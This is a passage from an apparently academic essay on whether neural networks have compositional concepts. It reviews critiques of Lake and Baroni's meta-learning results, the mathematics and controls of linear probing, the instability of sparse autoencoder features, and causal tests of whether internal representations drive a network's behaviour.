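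Accuracy on the harder phrase also depended on which colour appeared only on its own. It was 62% for green and 16% for yellow, although the same rules apply to both colours. Goodale and Mascarenhas report that Lake privately suggested shuffling the examples in case their original order was the problem. Shuffling raised accuracy for yellow to 41%, still below the 60% to 76% for other colours. It also showed that the order of the examples affected the answers, though it should be irrelevant. Some of the network's wrong answers, however, fit another way of grouping the words, which the examples don't clearly rule out.

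Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the rule for "thrice". The rules in training always produced two to eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour any number of times in this range, though less reliably for the higher numbers. It couldn't learn to repeat a colour nine times or to give it just once. When they trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles, it couldn't reliably repeat a colour four times either, even though it had practised with three and five.

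Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, looked at how new Lake and Baroni's test languages were. During training, Lake and Baroni had checked their network on 200 held-back languages. If we ignore which word has which meaning, 178 of these use a set of three rule patterns that had already occurred together in training. Only one contains a pattern that had never occurred in training. High scores on these languages therefore show mainly that the network can attach new words to familiar patterns.

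Even then, the network sometimes failed. An earlier paper, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025), found a held-back language where the network was right only 41% of the time. The language had one word for doubling and another for tripling, and the network confused them. The only example of the doubling word also contained the tripling word, but a careful reader could have worked out the difference from the other examples.

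Willkomm and colleagues' most telling experiment used two rules, one that reverses the order of its parts and one that keeps it. Both rules were of familiar kinds, and no phrase was longer than those in training. A transformer trained by Lake and Baroni's method reproduced every example correctly. But it failed on every phrase that required reversing, keeping and reversing again, and most of its answers were what three reversals would have produced. When the researchers gave it the inner part and the outer step as separate phrases, it got both right 98.8% of the time.

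This failure is harder to excuse than the others. Lake and Baroni had said their method would not work for rules or lengths unlike those in training, but these phrases were within the range of the network's training. If the network had a reusable representation of each rule, learning the parts should have been enough. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that it fits new words into structures it has already learned instead of working out the rules. A defender could say that it has reusable representations of colours but not of rules, which would be a limited kind of compositionality.

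### An ideal rule-follower or a person

None of these failures settles the dispute by itself, because the two sides judge the network by different standards. An ideal rule-follower would translate every phrase correctly, but people got nearly a fifth of the phrases wrong in Lake and Baroni's test. That error rate excludes five of the original 30 participants, who failed attention checks, and answers from people who hadn't mastered the relevant examples.

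Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that we should judge networks and people by the same evidence. They think that networks are still less compositional than people, but that the gap is smaller than ever. They also suggest that networks may sometimes fail for reasons other than not knowing the rules, as people do when they struggle with long sentences.

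Length is the best candidate for a cause of failure other than a missing concept. When Lake and Baroni told their best SCAN network how long the answer should be, its accuracy on long commands rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Willkomm and colleagues found that their networks had learned to stop after eight circles. When the first eight were correct and more should have followed, the networks still stopped at least 98% of the time. So a network's inability to repeat a colour nine times is weak evidence about whether it understands repetition.

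A failure can reasonably be blamed on interference only if something independent of the rule gets in the way, as the stopping habit does. If every habit from training counted as interference, no failure could ever count against a network. For example, the networks in Willkomm and colleagues' experiments mostly gave two circles when a rule called for just one, and this could be excused as a habit because every rule in training produced at least two. Interference doesn't explain why a network that can give three circles or five can't give four, or why it can do two steps separately but not together.

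Goodale and Mascarenhas object more fundamentally to using people as the standard. They argue that systematicity concerns competence, not performance, so even a network that made exactly the same errors as people would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They are right about that challenge. But whether a particular network has compositional concepts is a different question. We credit people with such concepts despite their mistakes, so it would be strange to demand perfect performance from a network.

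A third standard does not compare networks with either. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By this standard, a model can have an ability and still make an occasional error. But a drop from 62% to 16% because the colour is yellow counts against the ability, since a system that had it would still have it with a different colour.

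Nobody has yet tested people on the new phrases. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network. This is a guess, though it is hard to imagine someone who can triple a colour and repeat it five times but can't repeat it four times. Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that human performance on their hardest tests is unknown, so their results show that the network doesn't follow the rules perfectly, but not that it differs from people.

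### Whether language follows strict rules

It may also be wrong to use rules as the standard at all. In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue that networks' failures to obey strict rules may be an advantage, because natural language doesn't obey them either. Even "twice" is irregular. "Think twice" means "hesitate", and "work twice" sounds unfinished without "as hard". Likewise, green tea is more yellow than green, and a green card is a route to citizenship.

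On their view, speakers know a vast number of patterns, some quite general and others tied to particular words. One pattern is a period of time followed by "ago". Someone on a long drive can say "three rest stops ago" and be understood, because the listener knows the pattern and so treats rest stops as a measure of time. The words and a general rule aren't enough to give the phrase this meaning, so a network that applied rules mechanically would misunderstand many ordinary phrases.

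Not every departure from a rule should be treated as a failure. COGS, for example, includes tests of whether a network that has seen a verb in "Jane gave the cake to John" will accept it in "Jane gave John the cake". But English speakers don't extend this pattern to every verb, and "Explain him the problem" sounds wrong to them.

But the argument is a weak defence of the networks that failed with coloured circles, because the invented languages have no idioms and their rules have no exceptions. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that rules matter in mathematics, logic and programming, and the invented languages are much more like programming languages than like English. People also still combine concepts when they understand "three rest stops ago". They need the concepts of three and of a rest stop, and have to fit them into a pattern that usually contains something else, which is, if anything,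 a harder kind of combination.

### Training data and new proofs

Researchers know exactly what the small networks discussed so far were trained on, but with large language models, testers usually can't tell whether a combination is new. The model may have learned from the test itself or from close copies of it, a problem known as contamination. SCAN's commands and answers have been public for years, so a high score on them would be weak evidence if the model was trained on much of the web. The invented verb "dax" has also appeared in many papers, so it may not be new to such a model either.

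Testers can reduce the problem by inventing new material or asking for unlikely combinations. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of a model that wrote a Shakespearean-style proof that there are infinitely many primes. They also report that about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had grammatical structures not found in its training data. These results make it implausible that the models only repeat their training data. They don't show that the models can combine their concepts freely, because a model can produce new sentences by varying familiar ones, and the model determines which sentences it produces.

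Open problems in mathematics offer a stronger test, because their solutions can't be in the training data. To solve one, a model would have to find a new chain of steps, and a proof-checking program could confirm that every step was valid.

Such a proof would refute the claim that models can only repeat answers they have seen. Recombining familiar parts is what compositional concepts are for, so a model can have such concepts even if it only recombines what it has seen. Human mathematicians also build proofs from known definitions and steps. The more serious worry is that a model can only put new items into familiar patterns, as Willkomm and colleagues think the small network does. A long proof of an unexpected result would make that less likely, at least within mathematics, because each step has to fit the ones before it and a small mistake in combining them can ruin the whole argument.

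Still, one proof would not show systematicity, which is a pattern across many related abilities. The network that failed to combine two rules would have looked perfect if researchers had published only its correct answers. To learn whether the system behind a proof has a general concept of, say, a prime number, we would need to test it on many small variations of the same problem, including easy ones. A checker can also make an unreliable system look reliable, because the system can try many times and keep only what passes. A correct proof would therefore be better evidence of what the whole system can prove than of how consistently the model combines concepts.

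If a model mostly reused existing ideas in research tasks, that would be better evidence about which ideas it chooses than about which ones it can form. Someone who writes a conventional report still combines concepts in every sentence. Reusing ideas would be evidence against compositional concepts only if the model also failed when given a new combination to work with.

### Results that would settle the dispute

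For anyone who takes people as the standard, the missing experiment is to test people on Goodale and Mascarenhas's 100 phrases and Willkomm and colleagues' combined rules, with the same examples that the networks saw. If people fail on the same phrases, the networks' errors are no reason to deny that the networks have concepts we attribute to people. If people find nearly all the phrases easy, the networks lack something that people have, however close the original scores were.

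Lake and Baroni propose more broadly that networks can learn to be systematic through practice. Willkomm and colleagues suggest testing this by training networks on a much wider range of languages, then giving them combinations of rules that the training still leaves out. If the failures disappeared, that would strongly support the idea. If the networks now failed on slightly longer or less familiar combinations instead, the critics would be right that practice adds patterns without producing a general ability. To test the idea in a large language model, a developer would have to keep certain combinations out of the training data from the start, for example by removing every sentence in which a particular noun is the subject.

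Weissweiler and colleagues would need a different test, in which the right answer depends on how people understand a phrase. A researcher could put unfamiliar nouns into patterns like "three rest stops ago" and see whether a model interprets the resulting phrases as people do and rejects the ones people reject.

Goodale and Mascarenhas want an explanation of why minds that can think one thought can always think certain others, so no score would satisfy them. A network design would provide that explanation if every network built and trained that way had either all of a set of related abilities or none, and if researchers could show what about the design caused this. Willkomm and colleagues set a standard for a single network that also goes beyond behaviour, requiring researchers to recover the rules of a language from the network's internal states and show that those rules account for its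 answers. So far, these analyses have covered only individual tasks, such as applying one rule once.

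## What can be inferred from a high-dimensional representation?

The invented layer had only two numbers, so a direction in it was unlikely to separate many bridges from many other scenes by accident. A real layer may have 4,096 numbers, and some direction in a space that large will separate almost any two groups of pictures, unless there are thousands of pictures. Researchers can therefore easily find directions that look like concepts, but it is hard to work out which ones mean anything.

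### How many labellings a probe can fit

Suppose a researcher collects activation vectors for 4,000 photographs and labels each one "bridge" or "not a bridge" by coin toss. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe could normally fit all the labels, even though they are unrelated to what the photographs show.

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings a probe can fit. There are 2<sup>N</sup> ways to give N points one of two labels. A flat boundary through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) can produce

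$$C(N,D) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

of them in D dimensions. This assumes that the points are in general position, which means that no D of them lie on a single boundary of this kind.

The formula is easy to check in two dimensions. If a line rotates about the origin, the labelling changes whenever the line passes a point. It passes each point twice in a full turn, so it produces 2N labellings, which matches the formula. For four points, that is 8 of the 16 possible labellings.

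For higher dimensions, *Counting the learnable functions of structured data (2019)* outlines how Cover added one point at a time. Some labellings of the old points leave the new point's label open, because the boundary can swing across the new point without crossing an old one. Making the boundary pass through the new point uses up one dimension, so there are C(N, D−1) such labellings. Each of them becomes two labellings of the larger set, and every other labelling remains one, so

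$$C(N+1,D) = C(N,D) + C(N,D-1).$$

Repeating this step gives the formula. In ten dimensions, it has these results:

| Points | Share of labellings that a boundary can produce |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 3% |
| 40 | 0.05% |

Boundaries can produce every labelling when N is at most D, and exactly half of them when N is 2D. For 20 points in ten dimensions, that is 524,288 of 1,048,576. The share falls more abruptly in larger spaces. With 4,096 dimensions, boundaries can produce about 98% of the labellings of 8,000 points but only about 1% of the labellings of 8,400. Most probes also add a constant, *b* in the earlier formula, so their boundary needn't pass through the origin. This has the same effect as adding one dimension (*An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, 2023).

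Real activation vectors may not fill the whole space. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extended Cover's result to data with fewer dimensions than the space around them. If the photographs' vectors occupied a flat 50-dimensional region, a probe could fit half of all labellings of 100 photographs, however many dimensions the layer had. Cover's formula for the whole layer therefore gives the largest number of labellings a probe could fit.

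### What held-out data and control tasks add

Cover's count is about fitting points the probe has already seen. A probe that perfectly fits labels assigned by coin toss will still be right on only about half of new photographs. Researchers therefore test probes on held-out data, examples left out of training.

The same mathematics shows why this test is informative. Training data that a probe can fit perfectly may still leave a new point's label open, because some boundaries that fit the data put the point on one side and some put it on the other. Of the labellings that a probe can fit, the share that leave the new label open is C(N, D−1) divided by C(N, D). In ten dimensions, this is 65% after 20 points and still 28% after 40. If a probe usually gets new points right anyway, the labels must be related to how the network arranges its activation vectors.

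A probe might still learn the wrong relation between activations and labels. Suppose a researcher is looking for a general representation of nouns. The activation vector for a word probably also encodes which word it is, so a probe could learn separately that "dog", "river" and "bridge" are nouns. It would then do well on held-out sentences, because they mostly contain the same words as the training sentences.

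Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could achieve in this way. They gave each distinct word one of 45 grammatical labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Knowledge of grammar is no help with these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

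| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally accurate on the real labels, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising words. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Control tasks can also change how we compare layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), so the first layer's small lead may only mean that words are easier to identify from it.

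Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task, which makes the control unusually easy to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a type of probe that scored 74% on random labels, making it the least selective in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activation vectors. Memorising thousands of separate words would make the message long even if every label were correct.

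Random labels for words test only whether the probe memorises words, so other rival explanations need other controls. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether an activation vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help the model reach the answer without those steps. Vectors from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a vector's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher with the real labels, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

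*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings, takes high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property being probed. That seems too strong, because a selective probe can still read something that merely accompanies the property. For example, linear probes can read an object's direction of movement from networks that process video. But an object moving left is also in one place and then in another, so the probe might be combining representations of the two positions, and the network might not represent movement at all.

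Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, dealt with this by using videos of a white ball moving on a grey background. They chose the starting points so that, over the whole set, the ball was equally likely to be anywhere on the screen in every frame. A feature that depends only on the ball's current position then has the same average activity in every frame, so its average activity cannot rise and fall with the ball's speed. They found features whose average activity did rise and fall with speed in all three video networks they tested, but none in a network that processes one image at a time and so could not represent movement. The test shows that a feature depends on more than one frame, but not which aspect of movement it represents.

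### What a small cosine means

Researchers often compare directions by their cosine. Suppose the direction a probe finds for bridges in photographs has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction it finds for bridges in text. Whether that counts as a match depends on the cosine expected by chance.

The cosine of the angle between two random directions in D dimensions typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along an axis, the cosine is the second direction's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the second direction's D coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/D and each coordinate has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{D}$.

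A cosine of 0.1 is more than six times that size, and fewer than one random pair in a billion would reach it. But only 1% of one vector's squared length lies along the other, since that share is the square of the cosine. The two directions are therefore almost certainly related but still almost entirely different. If a paper reports only that a similarity is "highly significant", readers may not realise how little the directions overlap.

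The more directions a researcher searches, the higher the cosine similarity of the best match tends to be by chance. If a researcher compares one direction with 131,072 random ones, the best match will typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.07. Researchers should therefore compare the best match in a large list with the best match in a random list of the same size.

More importantly, real activation vectors are not random, so even unrelated ones can be similar. Suppose every vector in a layer is the sum of a part that all of them share and an equally long random part of its own. Any two vectors will then have a cosine of about 0.5, even those for "bridge" and "teaspoon". Subtracting the average vector removes the shared part, but the rest may still vary mainly along a few directions. If the variation were spread evenly over only 25 directions, a typical chance cosine would be 0.2.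 Li and colleagues, who found the misleading word-length direction in Gemma 2, also found that the model's autoencoder features were spread very unevenly across directions, especially in the middle layers.

The baseline therefore has to be based on the model's own vectors. A researcher can shuffle the labels on the real vectors, or draw random vectors that vary in the same pattern. Researchers used shuffling in the same study of Gemma 2 to test whether features that tend to be active together also point in similar directions, as features for mathematics and code seemed to. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled result. This rules out chance but doesn't measure how strong the relation is, because with some 16,000 features even a weak relation would be many standard deviations from chance.

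### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this kind of baseline to the features that autoencoders find. They trained some autoencoders normally and made others keep their directions close to random starting points. The two did about equally well on the usual tests, each of which has a maximum score of 1:

| Test | Directions kept near random | Normal training |
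|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activation vectors | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Predicting a feature's activity from a written description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising a topic from a single feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The "close to random" rule was loose, though. Each direction could move until its cosine with its starting point fell to 0.8, which is far enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start. This layer of Gemma 2 has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.02 away from zero. Training could therefore still change these directions a great deal.

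A stricter version, which fixed the directions completely, scored only 0.58 for rebuilding the vectors and about 0.6 for changing facts. But at one setting it matched the normal autoencoder at recognising topics, where both scored 0.70. The topic test is therefore very poor evidence that the model itself uses a direction. An autoencoder with tens of thousands of features will usually have one that correlates with any given topic, even if its directions are random. The tests on rebuilding vectors and changing facts do distinguish fixed random directions from learned ones, though less sharply than one would hope.

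Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data whose true features they knew. Each vector of 100 numbers was a sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200, and some features occurred much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the features that occurred most often. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on autoencoders.

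### Why there may be no single list of features

The artificial data had a correct list of features to recover, but a real network may not have one. Claude 3 Sonnet's San Francisco feature became eleven narrower features in a larger autoencoder, an example of what researchers call feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger lists can also merge features that smaller ones keep apart, so they don't just add harmless detail.

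Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and shape, can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". Nine features, one for each combination, can describe it with the single feature "blue square". If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each part has strength 1, the first description has a total activity of 2. The second has a total activity of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, which is the length of the combined vector. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the penalty on total activity is smaller for the second, so an autoencoder with enough features will tend to learn the combinations.

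The features an autoencoder finds in a model depend partly on the autoencoder, which makes them hard to use as evidence about compositional concepts. A "blue square" feature doesn't show that the model stores blue squares as a single unit, because the autoencoder could have merged two parts that the model keeps separate. Separate features for "blue" and "square" are also weak evidence that the model combines them, because the autoencoder may have had too few features to include the combinations.

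Leask and colleagues found signs of such merging in GPT-2. They trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions that a first had learned. The second autoencoder represented the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of broader ones, including science, famous people, Germany, and words beginning with a capital E. But these sums accounted for only 55% of the variation in the first autoencoder's directions, so those directions are not just combinations of a few broader ones.

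They also moved features from larger lists into smaller ones. In a list of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in a list of 768, and adding such features to the smaller list usually made the rebuilt vectors more accurate. One of these features responded to "make sure". Its nearest matches in the smaller list had cosine similarities of about 0.3. That is eight times the typical chance value for vectors of 768 numbers, the size used in GPT-2, but a match at that level accounts for only 9% of the feature's squared length.

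### When one feature absorbs another

The same penalty can leave gaps in a feature that otherwise looks clear. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature in Gemma 2 that was active for words beginning with S but not for "short", although the model could correctly give that word's first letter. A separate feature for "short" was active instead.

"Short" always begins with S, so an autoencoder can reduce the penalty by building "begins with S" into the "short" feature and leaving the general feature inactive. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a probe found for initial S. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the general feature was on other words, so it contributed about as much along that direction as the general feature did on those words. Turning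 it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Turning it off had no significant effect once they had removed the part of it that lay along the probe's direction.

A connection can therefore be important even when the cosine is small, or trivial even when the cosine is highly significant. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. A researcher who looked only at the general feature might conclude that the model's concept of "starts with S" had arbitrary exceptions, when the autoencoder had introduced them.

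In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) think that absorption is often an overlap between unfamiliar categories. They treat a feature's meaning as the set of inputs that activate it. In 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2, they took, for each letter, the narrowest feature that was active for at least 70% of the words and fragments beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these features closely matched the letter. The one for "b" was also active for "getBean" and "listBox", so its meaning was closer to "b near the start". A written rule for this feature scored 0.93 on held-out examples but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary, which shows that held-out data can mislead when they are too much like the training data.

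The odd letter categories probably come from the autoencoders rather than from Gemma's own concepts of letters. None of the autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues tested identified first letters as well as an ordinary linear probe did, so the model's activation vectors contained a better representation of the letter than the autoencoders' features did.

### Different lists from the same data

The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on the random numbers that start its training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, that differed only in those starting numbers. They shared just 30% of their features. This is more surprising than the effect of changing the size of the list, which is a substantive choice.

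In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 in this way, each with about 16,000 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature whose direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the original. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. That is much higher than 30%, perhaps because the lists of features were shorter. But a cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard, since the two directions can be about 45 degrees apart.

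The average combines many features that reappeared almost every time with a smaller group that almost never did. The unstable features were active less often and responded more to fragments of words. They were also less important, since turning off four times as many of them did less damage than turning off stable ones. But they weren't pure noise, because together the unstable features from one run covered much the same region of the space as those from another, even though the individual directions differed. We would expect this if the network used the region consistently and each autoencoder divided it up differently.

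### Features that are not single directions

A region can have a shape that no single direction describes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the days of the week form a loop, and its activations for colours lie on a curved surface. When they moved activation vectors gradually from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

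A loop suits the days of the week better than a line, because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday. If the seven days were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, moving forward a day would always be a turn of about 51 degrees. But a reading along a single direction would confuse some days. For example, the direction that points to Monday gives Tuesday and Sunday the same reading of 0.62. The straight path from Wednesday to Saturday also cuts across the circle, passing within 0.22 of the centre, where there is no day. This may be why pushing a model along a single feature often works badly.

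An autoencoder could describe this circle exactly with seven features, one for each day, or with three directions 120 degrees apart. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found messier mixtures of partly overlapping features. Two autoencoders could divide the same circle differently without either being wrong, which would explain some of the disagreement between training runs.

The activation vectors for all pictures in a category, such as bridges, form a cloud, and probe accuracy depends on both the cloud's size and the number of dimensions it spreads across. Chung and Abbott (2021) explain in *Neural population geometry* that a large cloud with few dimensions can be as easy to separate from others as a small one with many. Two networks with identical probe scores may therefore represent bridges quite differently.

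### Counting concepts

Given these results, it is a mistake to count a model's concepts by treating each feature as a detector for one concept. Researchers chose the number of features in the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, 34 million, so it does not show how many concepts the model had. A different penalty or starting point would have given a different list of the same length. In the circle example, one rule for finding the next day could appear as three features or seven.

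A set of features can still be useful even if it isn't the only possible set. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the number of features to suit the task. Similarly, a map of river basins and a map of dialects divide a country differently, but both can support true and useful statements about it. Someone who wants to know whether a model is processing legal text may need only a feature that reliably correlates with such text.

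This defence is sound, but it limits what we can infer from a feature. A feature that appears in only one autoencoder may reflect how that autoencoder was trained. Claims about a model's concepts are most trustworthy when they hold however we divide up its activation vectors. For example, a researcher might show that a group of directions carries information about bridges in every training run of the autoencoder, even if no single feature does.

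A concept can also be a group of features. In artificial data that Zhang and colleagues created, the best single feature for a category surrounded by others scored only 0.41, while requiring seven features to be active at once raised the score to 0.89. If a network represents the concept BRIDGE this way, a search for a single bridge feature will miss it. But searching through groups also makes a match by chance more likely, since 16,000 features form about 128 million possible pairs, so it requires a correspondingly stricter baseline.

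### Controls for a convincing claim

Suppose a researcher reports that a network has a general representation of bridges because a probe or feature identifies them accurately. Each other explanation of that result needs its own control:

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe could have fitted any labels | Shuffle the labels, train the probe again, and compare the two on held-out pictures |
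| The probe has memorised particular places | Give each place a random label, keep it for every picture of that place, and measure how well the same type of probe learns these labels |
| The probe responds to water or traffic | Test it on bridges over dry gullies and on rivers without bridges, after leaving all such pictures out of its training |
| The feature is the luckiest of thousands | Repeat the whole search with random directions that match the model's own variation, then test both winners on new pictures |
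| The feature comes from the autoencoder | Train autoencoders of several sizes from several starting points, and compare them with an ordinary probe |
| Any network would give the same result | Run the same analysis on an untrained network of the same design |

The researcher should choose these controls before seeing the results, and report both how much of the variation the direction accounts for and how likely the result would be by chance.

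To find out whether the representation is general, the researcher could train a probe for bridges on photographs alone and test it on drawings and written descriptions, as in tests of cross-condition generalisation. If the probe works on all three kinds of input, and better than any of the controls, the network has a shared code for bridges, however many bridge features an autoencoder finds. If each kind of input needs its own probe, and the probes' directions are no more alike than the model's own baseline predicts, the network probably has several separate detectors that people describe with the same word.

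## Do the parts found inside a network produce its behaviour?

A probe for bridges might pass all of these controls and still read information that the rest of the network does not use. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on problems that each depended on several hidden quantities. A probe could read these quantities from the activation vectors, but the transformer failed when new problems combined them in unfamiliar ways. It succeeded only with an added network that took the quantities as its input.

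### Carrying information and using it

According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation have converged on two conditions that an internal state must meet to represent something. The state must carry reliable information about that thing (the information condition), and the system must rely on this information in its later processing and behaviour (the use condition).

A language model continuing the sentence "The keys to the cabinet" should predict "are", because "keys" is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. To test the information condition, researchers train a probe to read from the activation vectors whether the subject is singular or plural, and try it on new sentences. To test the use condition, they remove that information, leave everything else intact, and see whether the model starts choosing the wrong verbs. Millière and Buckner report that when Lasri and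 colleagues (2022) erased this information, the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects.

Meeting both conditions does not show that the state can misrepresent number, which a representation must be able to do. Millière and Buckner propose a test that uses the model's own mistakes. Suppose the subject is singular but the model predicts a plural verb. If the probe reads "plural", researchers can shift the activation vector towards "singular" and check whether the model now predicts the right verb. If it does, the mistake probably came from an incorrect internal record of the subject's number.

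The probe's reading matters because a strong enough push towards "singular" might correct the verb whatever had caused the mistake. If the probe had read "singular" all along, the fault would probably lie in a later step. This test would be more convincing than the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, in which the researchers forced the error themselves. It is also clearer what the state is supposed to represent for grammatical number than for bridges, since training rewards a model for predicting the right verb.

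### Four tests on image networks

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned parts of Fodor's theory of concepts into tests for neural networks. They made images from eight basic concepts: three layouts (horizontal, vertical and ring), three shapes (rectangle, oval and polygon) and two kinds of edge (clean and fuzzy). These combine into 18 classes, each with an invented name. A "dax", for example, is a horizontal arrangement of clean-edged ovals.

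Lovering and Pavlick tested five networks. Three had already been trained on large collections of other images, and two were trained only on the new ones. For each network, they trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the final activation vector, and linear probes to read the layout, shape and edge.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the labels follow the right visual properties? | Change one property and keep the rest of the image as similar as possible | About 98% of labels correct |
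| Do the probes work on new combinations? | Train the probes on some classes and test them on others | About 75% correct after very limited training, and better with more varied classes |
| Can one part be removed separately? | Remove the layout, for example, and check the readings for layout, shape and edge | Largely yes |
| Does removing a part change the label as it should? | Remove the layout and see whether the classifier confuses classes that differ only in layout | No, for all five networks |

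The labels were less reliable when colour gave a misleading clue. In one version, 99% of the training images in each class had the same colour. When the colours no longer matched the classes, the three networks with earlier training still got about 75% right, compared with 5.6% for guessing. They had evidently relied on more than colour, although colour alone was almost enough to succeed in training.

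The last test addresses the use condition. Removing the layout should have left the classifier guessing the layout but able to get the shape and edge right. Instead, it still got the layout right far more often than chance, so it relied on more than the part that the probe read.

### Why the removal may have failed

To remove a concept, Lovering and Pavlick found a direction that separated its instances from others and removed each activation vector's component along that direction. They could repeat this step, but reported results after one round. Suppose two numbers in a layer both distinguish ovals from rectangles, and the probe uses one while the classifier uses the other. Setting the first number to zero would make the probe fail but leave the classifier's label unchanged. Further rounds didn't solve this problem because they also damaged the other concepts.

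The networks may instead represent "dax" as a separate unit, alongside "oval" and "horizontal". Lovering and Pavlick looked for signs that earlier layers build this unit from the parts. The parts became readable before the whole classes, and the classifier's error rate was close to what errors about the parts would predict. But in most of the networks, the classifier and the probes made mistakes on different images until the final layer. This mismatch is inconclusive, since the classifier and the probes might both be guessing when a layer doesn't yet distinguish two shapes.

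For the three pretrained networks, the researchers added the classifier afterwards and did not change the networks. The test therefore compares two ways of reading the same activation vector, and gives little evidence of how those networks use their own representations of shape and layout.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used a later method to look for parts among a network's connections. They trained networks to find the odd one out among four images. In one task, three images showed a shape that was both inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. They then searched for a small set of connections that could detect "inside" without detecting "touching", and deleted it from the original network. If the network had stored only the combination, the deletion should have harmed both judgements equally.

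In many cases, removing the part harmed the intended judgement more than others. The same was true of a small language model trained to spot sentences whose subjects and verbs did not agree. However, three of the results for image networks were no better than those from randomly initialised networks. This control is essential because a search through millions of connections can find a set that does a simple job even if training never created one. In a task that combined whether shapes touched with how many there were, the network had a compact part for touching, but its handling of number was more spread out.

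These results suggest that Lovering and Pavlick's failure was at least partly due to their method, but don't show that the parts are reusable. Lepori and colleagues mention earlier research by Csordás and colleagues, who found that the connections a network used for some SCAN commands often did not work for others. A part that handles "twice" in only some commands is less general than the concept TWICE.

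### How language models record what goes with what

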